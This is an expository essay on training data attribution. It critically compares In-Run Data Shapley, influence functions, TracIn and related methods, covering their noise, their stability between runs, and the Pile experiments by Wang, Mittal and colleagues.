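In the small examples so far, In-Run Data Shapley and influence functions disagreed without any randomness, because they measure different things. Wang, Mittal and colleagues add noise as another explanation. When they trained GPT-2 on part of the Pile, in-run values did better than influence function scores at finding texts to discard and, in most domains, at finding texts from the same domain as a validation text. They argue that this is because removing one training text may have a negligible effect on the final model, so scores from that model alone can be highly noisy, whereas in-run values use information from all the checkpoints during training. They don't measure the noise itself.

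"Noise" could mean three things here. A leave-one-out effect measured by retraining contains seed noise, because initialisation and data order change the loss from run to run. An influence function score contains errors from approximating the inverse Hessian, even for a fixed model. Retraining the model with a new seed may also change the score of the same text. These problems have different causes, and a small effect on the final model doesn't lead to all of them.

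### Small effects and noisy measurements

For a fixed model, an influence function score is a derivative. The parameters, the training data and the damping determine it, so an exact calculation returns the same number every time. Some software approximates the inverse Hessian by sampling the data at random, which makes the scores vary between calculations, but this variation shrinks with more computation.

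A small effect doesn't make the formula less accurate either. In the earlier model that predicts a mean, the formula's relative error is $1/n$, so it shrinks along with the effect as the dataset grows.

Measuring the effect by retraining does become harder. In the earlier violin example, removing the text raised the final loss by 0.002 on average, while the losses of two runs on identical data differed by 0.03, so comparing one run with the text to one without it would reveal almost nothing. Averaging over $R$ runs of each kind reduces the typical error to $0.03/\sqrt{R}$, so it takes 900 runs of each kind to reach 0.001, which is still half the size of the effect. An influence function never subtracts the losses of two separate runs, so this noise doesn't enter its score.

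In-run values are tiny too. An untrained GPT-2 that gives every token the same probability has a loss of about 10.8. If a run of 20,000 steps with 16 texts per batch lowered that to 3.75, the in-run values of the 320,000 texts would have to add up to 7.05, an average of about 0.00002 each. In an example from Wang, Mittal and colleagues, most in-run values were close to zero, with a few much higher. If a negligible effect were enough to make a score noisy, in-run values would be noisy too.

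### How many checkpoints contribute to a score?

Together, the in-run values use every checkpoint, but in a single-epoch run each text appears in only one batch, so its value depends on gradients from one checkpoint. An influence function also takes its gradients from one checkpoint, the final one, so neither method averages a text's score over the run.

Averaging scores over checkpoints could make them noticeably more consistent between runs. Suppose a text's score at any checkpoint is the sum of a stable part that is the same in every run and a random fluctuation. If the two parts vary equally across texts, single-checkpoint scores from two runs have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging each score over ten checkpoints with independent fluctuations raises the correlation to 0.91. TracIn-CP, a method from Pruthi and colleagues, adds up scores from saved checkpoints, which has the same effect as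 averaging. The real gain is probably smaller, since checkpoints from the same run share an initialisation and a data order.

In-run values also vary in a way that influence function scores don't, because the in-run method scores different texts at different checkpoints. If the three identical examples from the earlier run were shuffled, a different one would get the highest in-run value, while their influence function scores would stay equal. This variation accurately reflects each run, but it is noise to a developer who wants to know which examples to use next time.

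In-run Data Shapley values are deterministic for a given training run, which Wang, Mittal and colleagues count as an advantage over retraining-based Data Shapley. But influence functions are also deterministic once the final model is fixed, and with either method a new run can produce different scores.

### How the inverse Hessian amplifies differences

Influence functions do have a weakness that could make their scores erratic. They divide by the curvature, so a small change in a gradient can become a large change in the score. Suppose the validation gradient is 1 in every direction and one entry of a training gradient changes by 0.1, perhaps because the model comes from a different run. Leaving out the division by the number of texts, the effect depends on the curvature in that direction:

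| Curvature | Change in gradient dot product | Change in influence function score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 |

Damping limits the problem. A damping of 0.1 would reduce the last change from 10 to about 0.9. The inverse Hessian causes the amplification, so a gradient dot product at the same final checkpoint avoids it.

The best-known evidence that influence functions are unreliable is *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, by Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020). They began with a very small network trained on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, for which they could compute the Hessian exactly. They left out training examples one at a time, continued training from the final parameters, and compared the changes in loss with the influence scores. The Spearman correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, but 0.51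 without it. Without weight decay, the Hessian had flat directions and needed damping. In another test, widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Deeper networks also had lower correlations, and their losses had higher peak curvature.

Errors in computing the inverse explained little of this. Replacing the exact inverse with a sampling-based approximation lowered the correlations only slightly on Iris, though the drop was larger for deeper networks.

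For image classifiers, Basu and colleagues took the test image with the highest loss and the 40 training images with the most influence on it. With weight decay, they found these Spearman correlations between scores and measured effects:

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
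| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

Each correlation is based on 40 training images and one test image, so small differences mean little, but the correlation falls with depth on both datasets. The choice of test image also mattered. For an image with a typical loss, the correlation for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 was only 0.09. Weight decay did not reliably improve the correlation, since ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 scored 0.69 without it and 0.42 with it.

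Every retraining in these tests started from the finished model, so differences in initialisation can't explain the low correlations. Basu and colleagues partly blame high curvature, which makes the formula's extrapolation inaccurate. Repeating the measurement would not remove this kind of error.

Basu and colleagues' ImageNet experiment is harder to interpret. They trained a ResNet-50 on 1.2 million images, then left out each of the 50 highest-scoring images in turn and trained for two more epochs. The correlations between the scores and the measured effects were below 0.15 for both test images, but the measured effects varied widely. Two more epochs on the full dataset lowered the loss on one test image by 0.679. The test could hardly have detected the effect of a single image among shifts that large, even if the scores were right. The researchers suggest removing groups of images instead.

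*Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) returned to these experiments to examine their validation procedures, starting with models that satisfy the formula's convexity assumptions. Neither study compares influence functions with in-run values, so their results concern accuracy and don't show which method is noisier.

### Do the scores agree between runs?

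Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021) provide a closer test of the claim in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*. They trained small convolutional networks to distinguish zeros from ones in MNIST, and the letters A and B in CoMNIST, another handwriting dataset. Each task had roughly 800 to 1,000 training images and 200 test images. They changed one source of randomness at a time, using four seeds, and measured how well the scores from each pair of runs agreed. One of the scoring methods they tested was TracIn-Ideal, which is the same as the exact in-run value when each batch contains one example.

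The table gives the average Spearman correlation between runs.

| Score | New initialisation, MNIST | New initialisation, CoMNIST | New data order, MNIST | New data order, CoMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect, by retraining | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Influence function | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| TracIn-Ideal | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Gradient dot product, final checkpoint | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
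| TracIn-CP | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

On this evidence, Wang, Mittal and colleagues are right about influence functions. The influence function's rankings from two runs were almost unrelated, while TracIn-Ideal's agreed moderately well. But the gradient dot product also uses only the final model, and its rankings agreed between runs about as well as TracIn-Ideal's in one column and clearly better in the other three. So relying on the final checkpoint can't have made the influence function unstable. The inverse Hessian is the more likely cause, especially since Karthikeyan and Søgaard computed it exactly and still found that small changes in damping altered the scores a lot.

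For the most influential examples, however, TracIn-Ideal, the in-run score, was less stable than influence functions when only the data order changed. Two runs of TracIn-Ideal shared 19 percent of their top tenth of training images on MNIST and 22 percent on CoMNIST, compared with 33 and 32 percent for influence functions and about 10 percent expected by chance. With a new initialisation, TracIn-Ideal was again more stable, at 55 and 45 percent compared with 26 and 27 percent for influence functions.

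These were easy tasks with small networks. The networks saw the data more than once, so TracIn-Ideal could add up several steps for each image. In single-epoch pretraining it has only one step per text, so its scores could agree less between runs.

In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) made an even smaller change to the data order. They trained a network twice on a subset of MNIST and changed only the positions of the first two images from one class. An image scored high when the network saw it early and much lower when it came later. Over several shuffles, influence functions, TRAK and TracIn all had low consistency, so following the training run, as TracIn does, did not guarantee stable scores.

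A stable score can still be inaccurate, though. A score that measured only the brightness of each training image would be identical in every run but explain nothing about the model. Karthikeyan and Søgaard found that some of their most stable scores, including the gradient dot product, were the worst at detecting training examples that an attacker had planted. Averaging each method's scores over several models made them much more stable, and averaged TracIn detected the planted examples best on both datasets. Averaged influence functions worked well on one dataset and failed on the other.

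They also argue that some of the variation is real. How much a training step lowers the loss depends on both the example and the state of the model at that step. A network that already recognises slanted 1s learns little from another image of one, while a network from a different run might learn a lot from the same image. In that case, two different scores for the image can both be correct.

### Is the leave-one-out effect stable enough to estimate?

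In the top row of Karthikeyan and Søgaard's table, the measured leave-one-out effects agreed no better between runs than influence function scores did. This complicates using retraining as the standard. An unstable score may therefore accurately reflect an unstable effect.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, compared the size of these effects with the seed noise. They used 150 training images from three MNIST classes, and 500 from CIFAR-10, so they could leave out every image in turn. For each version of the dataset, they trained a two-layer convolutional network with ten seeds and kept the last five checkpoints of each run, which gave 50 models with an image and 50 without it. They then tested whether the average effect for each pair of training and test images differed from zero by more than the noise would explain.

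The table gives the average p-values. A high one means that noise hides the effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| Source of randomness | Dataset | Leave-one-out effect | Influence function | Gradient dot product | Gradient cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initialisation | MNIST | 0.331 | 0.352 | 0.363 | 0.003 |
| Initialisation | CIFAR-10 | 0.692 | 0.575 | 0.587 | 0.356 |
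| Batch composition | MNIST | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Batch composition | CIFAR-10 | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.517 | 0.236 |

When the initialisation varied, noise obscured most leave-one-out effects, and influence function scores were about as noisy as the effects they were meant to estimate. Batch composition mattered less, at least for the small network. On MNIST, with only the batches varying, the average p-value for leave-one-out effects rose from 0.025 for the two-layer network to 0.370 for a three-layer one. It reached 0.786 for a vision transformer, a larger kind of image model in which Nguyen and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters.

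It is safer to compare the p-values in the table with each other than to take each one at face value. If removing an image had no effect, a well-calibrated test would give an average p-value of 0.5, yet some of the averages in the table are higher. This is probably because the models trained with and without an image start from the same ten initialisations. Much of the seed noise then cancels in the average difference, but the test treats the two sets of models as independent.

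The dot product looks much less stable here than in Karthikeyan and Søgaard's results. This may be because they compared rankings, which stay the same if every score doubles from one run to the next, whereas such a change counts as noise in the p-values. Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of the gradients, so its low p-values fit this explanation. Nguyen and colleagues still distrust cosine similarity, because they consider a score overconfident if it is much more stable than the effect it estimates.

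Their influence function scores also correlated strongly with the dot products, as they would under heavy damping. This may be why the influence function did much worse than the dot product in one study and about as well in the other.

In the main MNIST experiment, none of the average scores correlated with the average leave-one-out effects. Ten seeds may have been too few to measure those effects. But the scores correlated with the result of one extra training step on the image, which suggests that they measure a local change in the finished model, much as Bae and colleagues concluded. If so, the scores disagree with retraining partly because the two measure different things, and averaging over more seeds wouldn't remove that part of the disagreement.

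In most of the experiments, a few pairs of images had effects that stood out from the noise. Pairs with stable leave-one-out effects also tended to have stable scores. Nguyen and colleagues recommend relying on attribution only for such pairs. Finding them takes repeated training, which is rarely possible for a large language model.

### Predicting a distribution of models

Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat seed noise as part of what attribution should predict. In their view, leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". A good method should predict how the distribution of trained models shifts when an example is left out of training, even if it can't predict the outcome of any single run.

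Their procedure is:

1. Train the model several times on the full dataset, with different seeds.
2. For each finished model, use unrolled differentiation or an influence function to predict how its parameters would differ without the example, and move them by that amount.
3. Compare the outputs of the original models with those of the adjusted models.

The comparison can use the mean or variance of the outputs, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to move to become the other.

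They tested the idea on a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. For individual runs, unrolled differentiation predicted how the outputs would look after removing one example, but the correlation between these predictions and the outputs of retrained models was close to zero. When they averaged both the predictions and the retrained outputs over hundreds of seeds, the correlation approached 0.9. The retrained models used different seeds from the originals, so the agreement didn't depend on matching the runs.

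This weakens any case against an attribution method when the evidence comes from only a few retrainings, as it does in some of the fragility results. It doesn't show that a score from one run is reliable, because the predictions had to be averaged too. The experiment also used unrolled differentiation, so its relevance to influence functions depends on how closely the two methods agree.

The convergence proof by Mlodozeniec and colleagues shows why they come to agree in long runs. Unrolled differentiation tracks a response $r$, which measures how sensitive the current parameters are to the weight of an example. With the batches averaged out, and leaving out the factor of $1/n$, each training step updates it as follows:

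$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta_t H_t)\, r_t + \eta_t\, g_z$$

At each step, the response shrinks in proportion to the curvature, and the example adds to it. In a direction with a curvature of 0.2, a gradient of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the response shrinks by 2 percent per step and gains 0.1. It climbs from 0 to about 4.3 after 100 steps and levels off at 5, where the shrinkage equals the gain. That limit is the gradient divided by the curvature, which is what an influence function calculates.

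Nothing in this argument requires the loss to have a single lowest point. The run only has to settle at some local minimum, and the influence function then describes how that minimum moves. The proof does need other conditions:

- The learning rate must decay slowly enough for training to keep making progress, but fast enough for the randomness to die out.
- The parameters must stay bounded and approach a local minimum quickly enough.
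- The example's gradient must have no component in the flat directions at the minimum, or the response would grow without limit.
- Curvatures other than zero must not come arbitrarily close to zero.

Even then, the influence function may miss a part of the response that lies in the flat directions and depends on the history of the run. On the concrete data, this part hardly affected the predictions, and late in training the two methods' predictions reached a correlation of about 0.9.

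Another of their proofs derives the same formula without following the training steps. It assumes that trained models follow a Boltzmann distribution, in which parameters become exponentially less likely as their loss rises. When nearly all the probability lies at the lowest loss, an influence function gives the small shift that best turns the distribution of models trained on all the data into the distribution of models trained without the example.

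These proofs show that influence functions can make sense for non-convex losses, but the proofs don't cover a language model that stops training after one pass through its data, well before it settles at a minimum. For such a model, an influence function gives too much weight to flat directions, as it did in the earlier comparison with SOURCE. This error is systematic, so averaging over seeds wouldn't remove it. In the GPT-2 experiments, Wang, Mittal and colleagues also computed the influence scores from only the last linear layers, which could make the scores less accurate without making them noisier.

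Predicting the mean may not be enough for every purpose. Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed random subsets of the data, retrained, and ranked the subsets by their effect on the mean and by the Wasserstein distance. The top tenths of the two rankings shared only about half their subsets. When they ranked by change in variance, the overlap with the ranking by mean was 8 percent on the concrete data and 11 percent on MNIST. Of the methods they tested, only unrolled differentiation predicted changes in variance well.

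Panda and colleagues show how the average can mislead. Suppose removing one harmful training example always raises a model's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing another raises it by 1 point, but only in one run out of ten. The average gain is the same. A developer who trains once is more likely to benefit from removing the first, but one who trains many models and keeps the best would gain more from removing the second.

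They therefore define influence by how easily someone could tell, from a model's behaviour, whether its training data included the example. They prove that a single number, $\mu$, is enough to describe this when training is made up of many similar steps. For two bell curves of equal width, $\mu$ is the shift in the average divided by the spread between runs. The best possible guess from one run is right 52 percent of the time at $\mu = 0.1$ and 93 percent of the time at $\mu = 3$.

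Estimating $\mu$ directly would take hundreds of training runs. Panda and colleagues estimate it from one run by comparing gradient dot products for batches with and without the example, step by step. Each dot product is a first-order estimate of a batch's effect on the loss, as in In-Run Data Shapley, but here the spread of the values matters as well as their size. The resulting scores were mostly consistent when the data order changed, and on the language model Llama-3.1-8B they identified planted fine-tuning examples that had shifted the model's opinions. But a single run has only one initialisation, and in experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, initialisation added more noise than the batches did.

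## What did the experiments on the Pile find?

Wang, Mittal and colleagues offered the noise argument as an explanation for their results in language model pretraining. In-run values did better than influence function scores at finding training texts from the same domain as a validation text, finding the source of a rewritten passage, and choosing texts to discard. The advantage was large in some domains and slight in the discarding test. But the two methods differed in other ways besides the checkpoints they used, so we can't tell from these results whether the checkpoints caused the advantage.

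### The data and the training runs

Gao, Biderman and colleagues combined 22 collections of text, from court opinions to chat logs, in *The Pile*. Wang, Mittal and colleagues trained on *Pile Uncopyrighted*, a version without five collections of books, subtitles and web pages that made up about a quarter of the original. They cut the data into chunks of 1,024 tokens and counted each chunk as one text. Most of the experiments used GPT-2 Small, trained with AdamW on 16 texts per step.

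The appendix gives two run lengths. Under the general settings, training stops after 500,000 steps, or about 8 billion tokens. But the scores for the discarding test came from a run of 20,000 steps, which covers 320,000 texts and about 330 million tokens. The paraphrase test also ranked about 320,000 texts, so it probably used a run of the same length.

This matters for the influence function, which assumes that training has settled at a minimum. If its scores came from step 20,000, the "final" model had completed only 4 percent of the longest run. The learning rate peaked at 0.0006 after 2,000 steps and had a minimum of 0.00006. On a schedule planned for 500,000 steps, it would still have been close to its peak at step 20,000. Wang, Mittal and colleagues don't state which checkpoint they used. (The in-run formulas have a mismatch of their own, since they assume plain gradient updates instead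 of AdamW.)

### Finding texts from the same domain

For each of 16 domains, Wang, Mittal and colleagues took a random batch of validation texts and ranked the training texts by their value for that batch. They then counted how many of the top 1,000 came from that domain. The table starts with the domains where the ratio of the count for second-order in-run values to the count for the influence function was highest.

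| Domain | In-run, second order | Influence function | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| EuroParl | 14.8 | 4.1 | 6.3 |
| Wikipedia | 18.9 | 5.5 | 18.6 |
| Stack Exchange | 20.0 | 6.5 | 37.2 |
| FreeLaw | 16.9 | 5.7 | 72.6 |
| Ubuntu chat logs | 11.5 | 4.3 | 12.5 |
| DM Mathematics | 24.5 | 10.1 | 34.6 |
| Gutenberg books | 15.3 | 8.8 | 25.9 |
| PubMed abstracts | 16.6 | 10.2 | 28.6 |
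| GitHub | 29.0 | 17.9 | 18.8 |
| NIH grant abstracts | 1.9 | 1.2 | 4.1 |
| Patent backgrounds | 11.1 | 7.4 | 23.0 |
| Hacker News | 3.8 | 2.6 | 9.9 |
| ArXiv | 50.0 | 41.7 | 44.8 |
| PubMed Central | 31.1 | 26.9 | 53.7 |
| PhilPapers | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

It is unclear what units the scores are in, because they are higher than the measure's definition allows. Wang, Mittal and colleagues define the measure, normalised recall, as the domain's share of the top 1,000 texts divided by its share of the Pile. GitHub accounts for 7.6 percent of the Pile by size. Even if all of the top 1,000 texts were GitHub code, its score would be 100 divided by 7.6, or about 13, but the table lists 29. PubMed Central accounts for 14.4 percent, so its maximum is about 7, but every method scores above 26. Leaving out the five collections raises the remaining domains' shares and lowers these maximums further. Counting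 documents instead of bytes would also lower GitHub's maximum, to about 12.

The figures may be plain percentages of the top 1,000. Any division by a domain's share would affect all the methods in a row equally, so the methods can be compared within a row. But a higher score for ArXiv than for Wikipedia doesn't show that ArXiv texts were easier to find.

The second-order values beat the influence function in 15 of the 16 domains, by a factor of about 1.7 in the median domain. The exception was PhilPapers, where both methods found almost nothing. The first-order values also beat the influence function in 15 domains and did slightly worse on Gutenberg books. Each domain's results come from one batch of validation texts and have no error bars, so small differences mean little, but such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

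The in-run method achieved this even though its values shrink as training goes on, which gives texts from early steps an advantage in the ranking whatever their domain. Influence function scores don't have this bias.

Second-order values also beat first-order values in 14 domains, sometimes clearly, as on Gutenberg books (15.3 against 8.7). This is surprising because the curvature term barely improved the predicted loss changes in the approximation tests. Perhaps the term matters more for texts with the largest gradients, which are also the most likely to reach the top 1,000.

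BM25 beat the second-order values in 11 domains and tied in one. Its lead was largest on FreeLaw, a collection of court opinions, where legal vocabulary identifies the domain. It did worse on GitHub, ArXiv and EuroParl, and marginally worse on Wikipedia. EuroParl contains parliamentary proceedings in 21 languages, so a query in one language shares few words with most of the collection, which may explain BM25's low score there. Wang, Mittal and colleagues take the second-order values' better results in these four domains as a sign that gradients can capture similarity of meaning, though finding similar texts doesn't show which texts changed the model.

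### Finding the source of a rewritten passage

The paraphrase test asks how highly each method ranks a training text when the validation text is a rewritten version of it. Wang, Mittal and colleagues chose three training texts: a Wikipedia passage about a Malaysian band, a CNN article about Barack Obama's election, and a passage from princeton.edu about the industrial production of ammonia. For each, they used GPT-4 to produce four validation texts:

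- The original passage, presented as the answer to a writing instruction.
- A paraphrase.
- A heavier paraphrase that GPT-4 had to make look less like the original.
- A new instruction and answer on a loosely related topic, such as a classical violinist who tries jazz.

The table gives the original text's average rank among about 320,000 training texts.

| Validation text | In-run, first order | In-run, second order | Influence function | BM25 |
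|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original passage with instruction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 32.3 | 32 | 39.3 | 1.6 |
| Similar topic | 145.6 | 141.6 | 292 | 20,917.3 |

Wang, Mittal and colleagues suggest that the influence function ranked the source lower because leave-one-out estimates are noisy. However, an average rank of 292 is in the top 0.1 percent, so both gradient methods were very good at finding the source. Each average also covers only three source texts, so a single text can change it a lot. For example, in-run ranks of 5, 20 and 400 and influence function ranks of 5, 20 and 851 would give nearly the same averages as the last row, even though the two methods would rank two of the three texts identically.

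BM25 did best on the heavy paraphrases, which kept the names of people, places and songs. On similar topics, its average rank was only in the top 7 percent. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that gradients pick up something other than shared words. The evidence is weaker for one of the three texts, a CNN article on Obama's win. Both it and its "similar topic" counterpart, about the Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage, open with the morning after and a New York Times headline, so the gradients may have matched a sentence pattern instead of a topic.

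Wang, Mittal and colleagues conclude that owners of training data should receive a share of royalties even when a model's output doesn't resemble their work. The ranks only partly support this. A rank of 142 means that the source text had a higher value than nearly all other texts, but not that its value was large. Because only a few in-run values were much above zero, the text's owner might deserve a noticeable share or almost none. Setting royalties would require the values themselves. It would also help to know how other training texts about musicians ranked for the violinist story, since the band's passage may have been one of many that helped about equally.

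### Removing texts with harmful values

The filtering experiment is the only one of the three that tested the scores by training another model. It had four steps:

1. Train GPT-2 for 20,000 steps on texts from a random subset of the Pile containing about 10 billion tokens.
2. Score the texts used in that run by their value for the Pile's validation set.
3. Discard those with negative values, which were about 16 percent by the second-order formula.
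4. Train a new model on the remaining data for 10,000 steps with the same settings.

The new model reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25 percent fewer steps than the original run, with either first-order or second-order scores. Filtering with the influence function also made the loss fall faster, but by slightly less. Wang, Mittal and colleagues repeated the experiment with Pythia-410M, a model about three times as large, and the loss again fell significantly faster after filtering.

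The "remaining data" must mean the roughly 270,000 scored texts that were not discarded. Removing 51,000 texts from the full 10 billion tokens would cut the data by only about 0.5 percent, which could hardly speed up training by a quarter. A run of 10,000 steps uses 160,000 texts, so the new model could be trained without repeating any.

Some of the discarded texts were worthless, including chunks from PubMed Central that were nothing but blank space, long rows of digits, and strings of symbols left by faulty web crawling. Simple rules could catch such texts without computing gradients, and a comparison with a rule-based filter would show how much the in-run values add. Other discarded texts looked normal. Wang, Mittal and colleagues think these differed too much from the validation set, which would make them unhelpful for that set but not bad data.

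The result is still encouraging for in-run values. Each value describes a single step of the old run, and a text that raised the validation loss at step 300 might have lowered it at step 15,000. Discarding the texts that raised the loss nevertheless helped a new model, so the sign of the value must carry over between runs to some extent, at least for texts as a group.

The small gap between the methods is less informative. Wang, Mittal and colleagues don't report repeated runs with different seeds, or how many texts the influence function removed. A zero cut-off could remove quite different shares of the texts under the two methods, and then the gap would partly reflect the amount of data removed.

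Filtering this way doesn't save computation for a single model. The new run lasted 10,000 steps, so a 25 percent saving can't be more than about 3,300 steps, while the scoring run took 20,000. It could save computation overall if several later models were trained on the cleaned data.

### Which domains help with mathematics?

In-run values can also show how contributions change during training. Wang, Mittal and colleagues used a mathematical text as the validation example, added up the second-order values of the texts in each domain, and tracked the totals over the first 10,000 steps.

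ArXiv, which consists mostly of papers in mathematics, physics and computer science, had a far larger share of the value than of the data. One high-valued text described interactions between subatomic particles called mesons. A low-valued one contained news headlines about coronavirus testing and self-driving cars in San Diego. The domains' shares of the value changed quickly at the start of training and then settled.

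Pile-CC, a general crawl of the web, makes up about a quarter of the filtered data. Its texts helped with the mathematical validation text for the first few steps, then became harmful, and finally had almost no effect. Wang, Mittal and colleagues suggest that general text first teaches the model grammar and common knowledge, after which only specialised text is useful. That is plausible, but they show it for only one kind of validation text.

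The shares may settle partly because of how they are calculated. If they are running totals, early steps dominate them because early values are the largest. Suppose a domain contributes 30 of the first 100 units of value and none of the next 10. Its share falls only from 30 to 27 percent. The shares also leave out any domain whose total is negative, so a domain whose total crosses zero changes every other domain's percentage. Calculating values separately for each stretch of training would show more clearly when a domain stops helping.

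### The influence function used only the last layers

Wang, Mittal and colleagues computed the influence scores "on the last linear layers in GPT2 model," according to the appendix to an earlier version of their paper. The conference version omits this sentence, but the paraphrase ranks are identical in both versions, so the published comparison probably still uses last-layer scores.

In-run values, by contrast, came from the whole model. Wang, Mittal and colleagues object to last-layer TracIn scores, partly because of a problem called the cancellation effect, and the same objection applies to their own baseline.

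*First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) described this effect. In a classifier's last layer, many different texts have similar representations, so their gradients fall on the same weights, often with opposite signs. These gradients cancel out and the weights barely change, but each text still gets a large score for its own gradient.

Suppose a model has one weight in the last layer and one in an early layer. The learning rate is 0.1 and the validation gradient is 1 for both weights.

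| | Last-layer weight | Early-layer weight |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of text P | 5.0 | 0.1 |
| Gradient of text Q | −4.9 | 0.3 |
| Distance the weight moves | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Score of P | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Score of Q | −0.49 | 0.03 |

The early-layer weight accounts for four fifths of the predicted fall in the validation loss, and in that layer Q helps more than P. But the last-layer scores are so much larger that P scores higher whether we use the last layer alone or add the scores from both layers.

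Yeh and colleagues measure cancellation by adding up the lengths of all the texts' gradients, each multiplied by the learning rate, and dividing by the distance the weights moved. In the example, the ratio is 99 for the last-layer weight and 1 for the early one. In a small network that sorted news articles by topic, the ratio was 1,863 for the first layer and 2,966 for the last. The average cosine similarity between two texts' gradients also rose, from 0.035 in the first layer to 0.23 in the last.

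They then tested whether the choice of layer affects how useful the scores are. Their proposed alternative applies TracIn to the word embeddings, the first layer of a language model, which holds a list of numbers for each word. For each test text, they removed the 10 to 100 training texts that a method rated most helpful, retrained the model ten times, and measured how far its prediction for the correct class fell. The table gives the average fall, so a higher number means the method found texts that mattered more.

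| Task and model | Influence function, last layer | TracIn, last layer | TracIn, word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, BERT | 0.008 | 0.013 | 0.100 |
| News topics, BERT | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.166 |
| Toxic comments, RoBERTa | 0.011 | −0.001 | 0.030 |

The first two columns give nearly the comparison that is missing for GPT-2. Both methods used the last layer, but only TracIn used several checkpoints and only the influence function used curvature. They performed about equally badly with BERT, and the influence function did better with RoBERTa. Changing the layer made a much larger difference than changing the method.

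The gradient for a word passes back through all the higher layers, so it depends on context. This helps explain why word embeddings work so well even though two texts can have a nonzero score only if they share at least one word or marker. In one of the paper's examples, the gradients for "not" were similar when two sentences both used it as a negation, but nearly unrelated when one used it in "not only".

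These results may not carry over to GPT-2, because Yeh and colleagues studied classifiers and warn that their finding may not hold for models that generate text. Influence functions also use the inverse Hessian, which divides by the curvature. This should shrink the contribution of weights with large gradients from many texts, since those weights usually have high curvature. In the example with P and Q, it could even restore the right order. But the last-layer influence function still gave poor results, so the inverse Hessian didn't solve the problem in practice.

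Later work casts doubt on cancellation as the cause. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, added wrong labels to eight language tasks, removed the 30 percent of examples with the lowest scores, and retrained. The cancellation ratio had little or no correlation with accuracy after retraining. Nevertheless, when the researchers averaged scores over validation examples, those from the last layer filtered the data worst. On Mistral 7B, the best layers beat the worst by 10 to 15 percent and were usually attention layers in the early or middle part of the model.

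However, Vitel and Chhabra also tried voting instead of averaging. Each validation example voted for the training examples it scored lowest, so a few huge scores couldn't dominate. With voting, TracIn's last-layer scores rose from twelfth place to a tie for first on Mistral. On a small Llama model, no layer or method did better than removing examples at random. Using only the last layers therefore probably hurt the influence function on the Pile, but studies of other models can't establish by how much.

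### A test where the gap almost disappears

Wang, Mittal and colleagues also ran a small experiment on images, which gives more reason to doubt the checkpoint explanation. They mislabelled 10 percent of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, trained a ResNet-18 for 50 epochs, and checked whether each method gave the mislabelled images lower values than the correctly labelled ones. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, with the standard deviation over three versions of the dataset.

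| Method | AUROC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| KNN-Shapley | 0.760 | 0.018 |
| In-run, second order | 0.680 | 0.048 |
| In-run, first order | 0.678 | 0.045 |
| Influence function | 0.654 | 0.054 |
| TRAK, 25 checkpoints | 0.617 | 0.021 |
| TRAK, 15 checkpoints | 0.609 | 0.028 |
| Retraining-based Data Shapley | 0.582 | 0.029 |
| LESS | 0.550 | 0.032 |
| TRAK, 5 checkpoints | 0.542 | 0.025 |
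| TRAK, 1 checkpoint | 0.511 | 0.012 |

The in-run values lead the influence function by only 0.026, about half of either method's standard deviation, and Wang, Mittal and colleagues call the two comparable. Yet information from many checkpoints should help most here, because the network saw every image 50 times and an in-run value adds up 50 terms from different stages of training. On the Pile, each text's value came from a single step. If averaging over checkpoints explained the advantage on the Pile, we would expect at least as large an advantage on the images, although the models and tasks differ in many other ways.

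The best method, KNN-Shapley, used no intermediate checkpoints. It takes the features that a network computes for each image and calculates Shapley values for a simple classifier that copies the labels of the five nearest images. An image whose neighbours have a different label gets a low value, so the method is well suited to finding wrong labels.

The same experiment included a data selection test, where the network trained only on the images with the highest values. With 80 percent of the images kept, close to the 84 percent kept on the Pile, in-run values and the influence function both gave an accuracy of 0.580, compared with 0.559 for random selection. With 20 percent kept, random selection did best at 0.350, followed by in-run values at 0.342 and the influence function at 0.320. Selecting only the highest-valued images can leave a dataset with too little variety.

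### What LESS and TRAK add

LESS and TRAK can both use several checkpoints, but their results conflict on whether intermediate checkpoints help, and neither is a clean test.

Xia, Malladi and colleagues designed LESS for choosing fine-tuning data. According to *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (2025), it first trains a model briefly on a random part of the data and saves a checkpoint after each epoch. At each checkpoint, it compresses the training and validation gradients and measures the cosine similarity between them. It then adds up these similarities, weighting each by the average learning rate in its epoch, to get the final score. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) adds that LESS replaces the plain training gradient with the update that the Adam optimizer would make.

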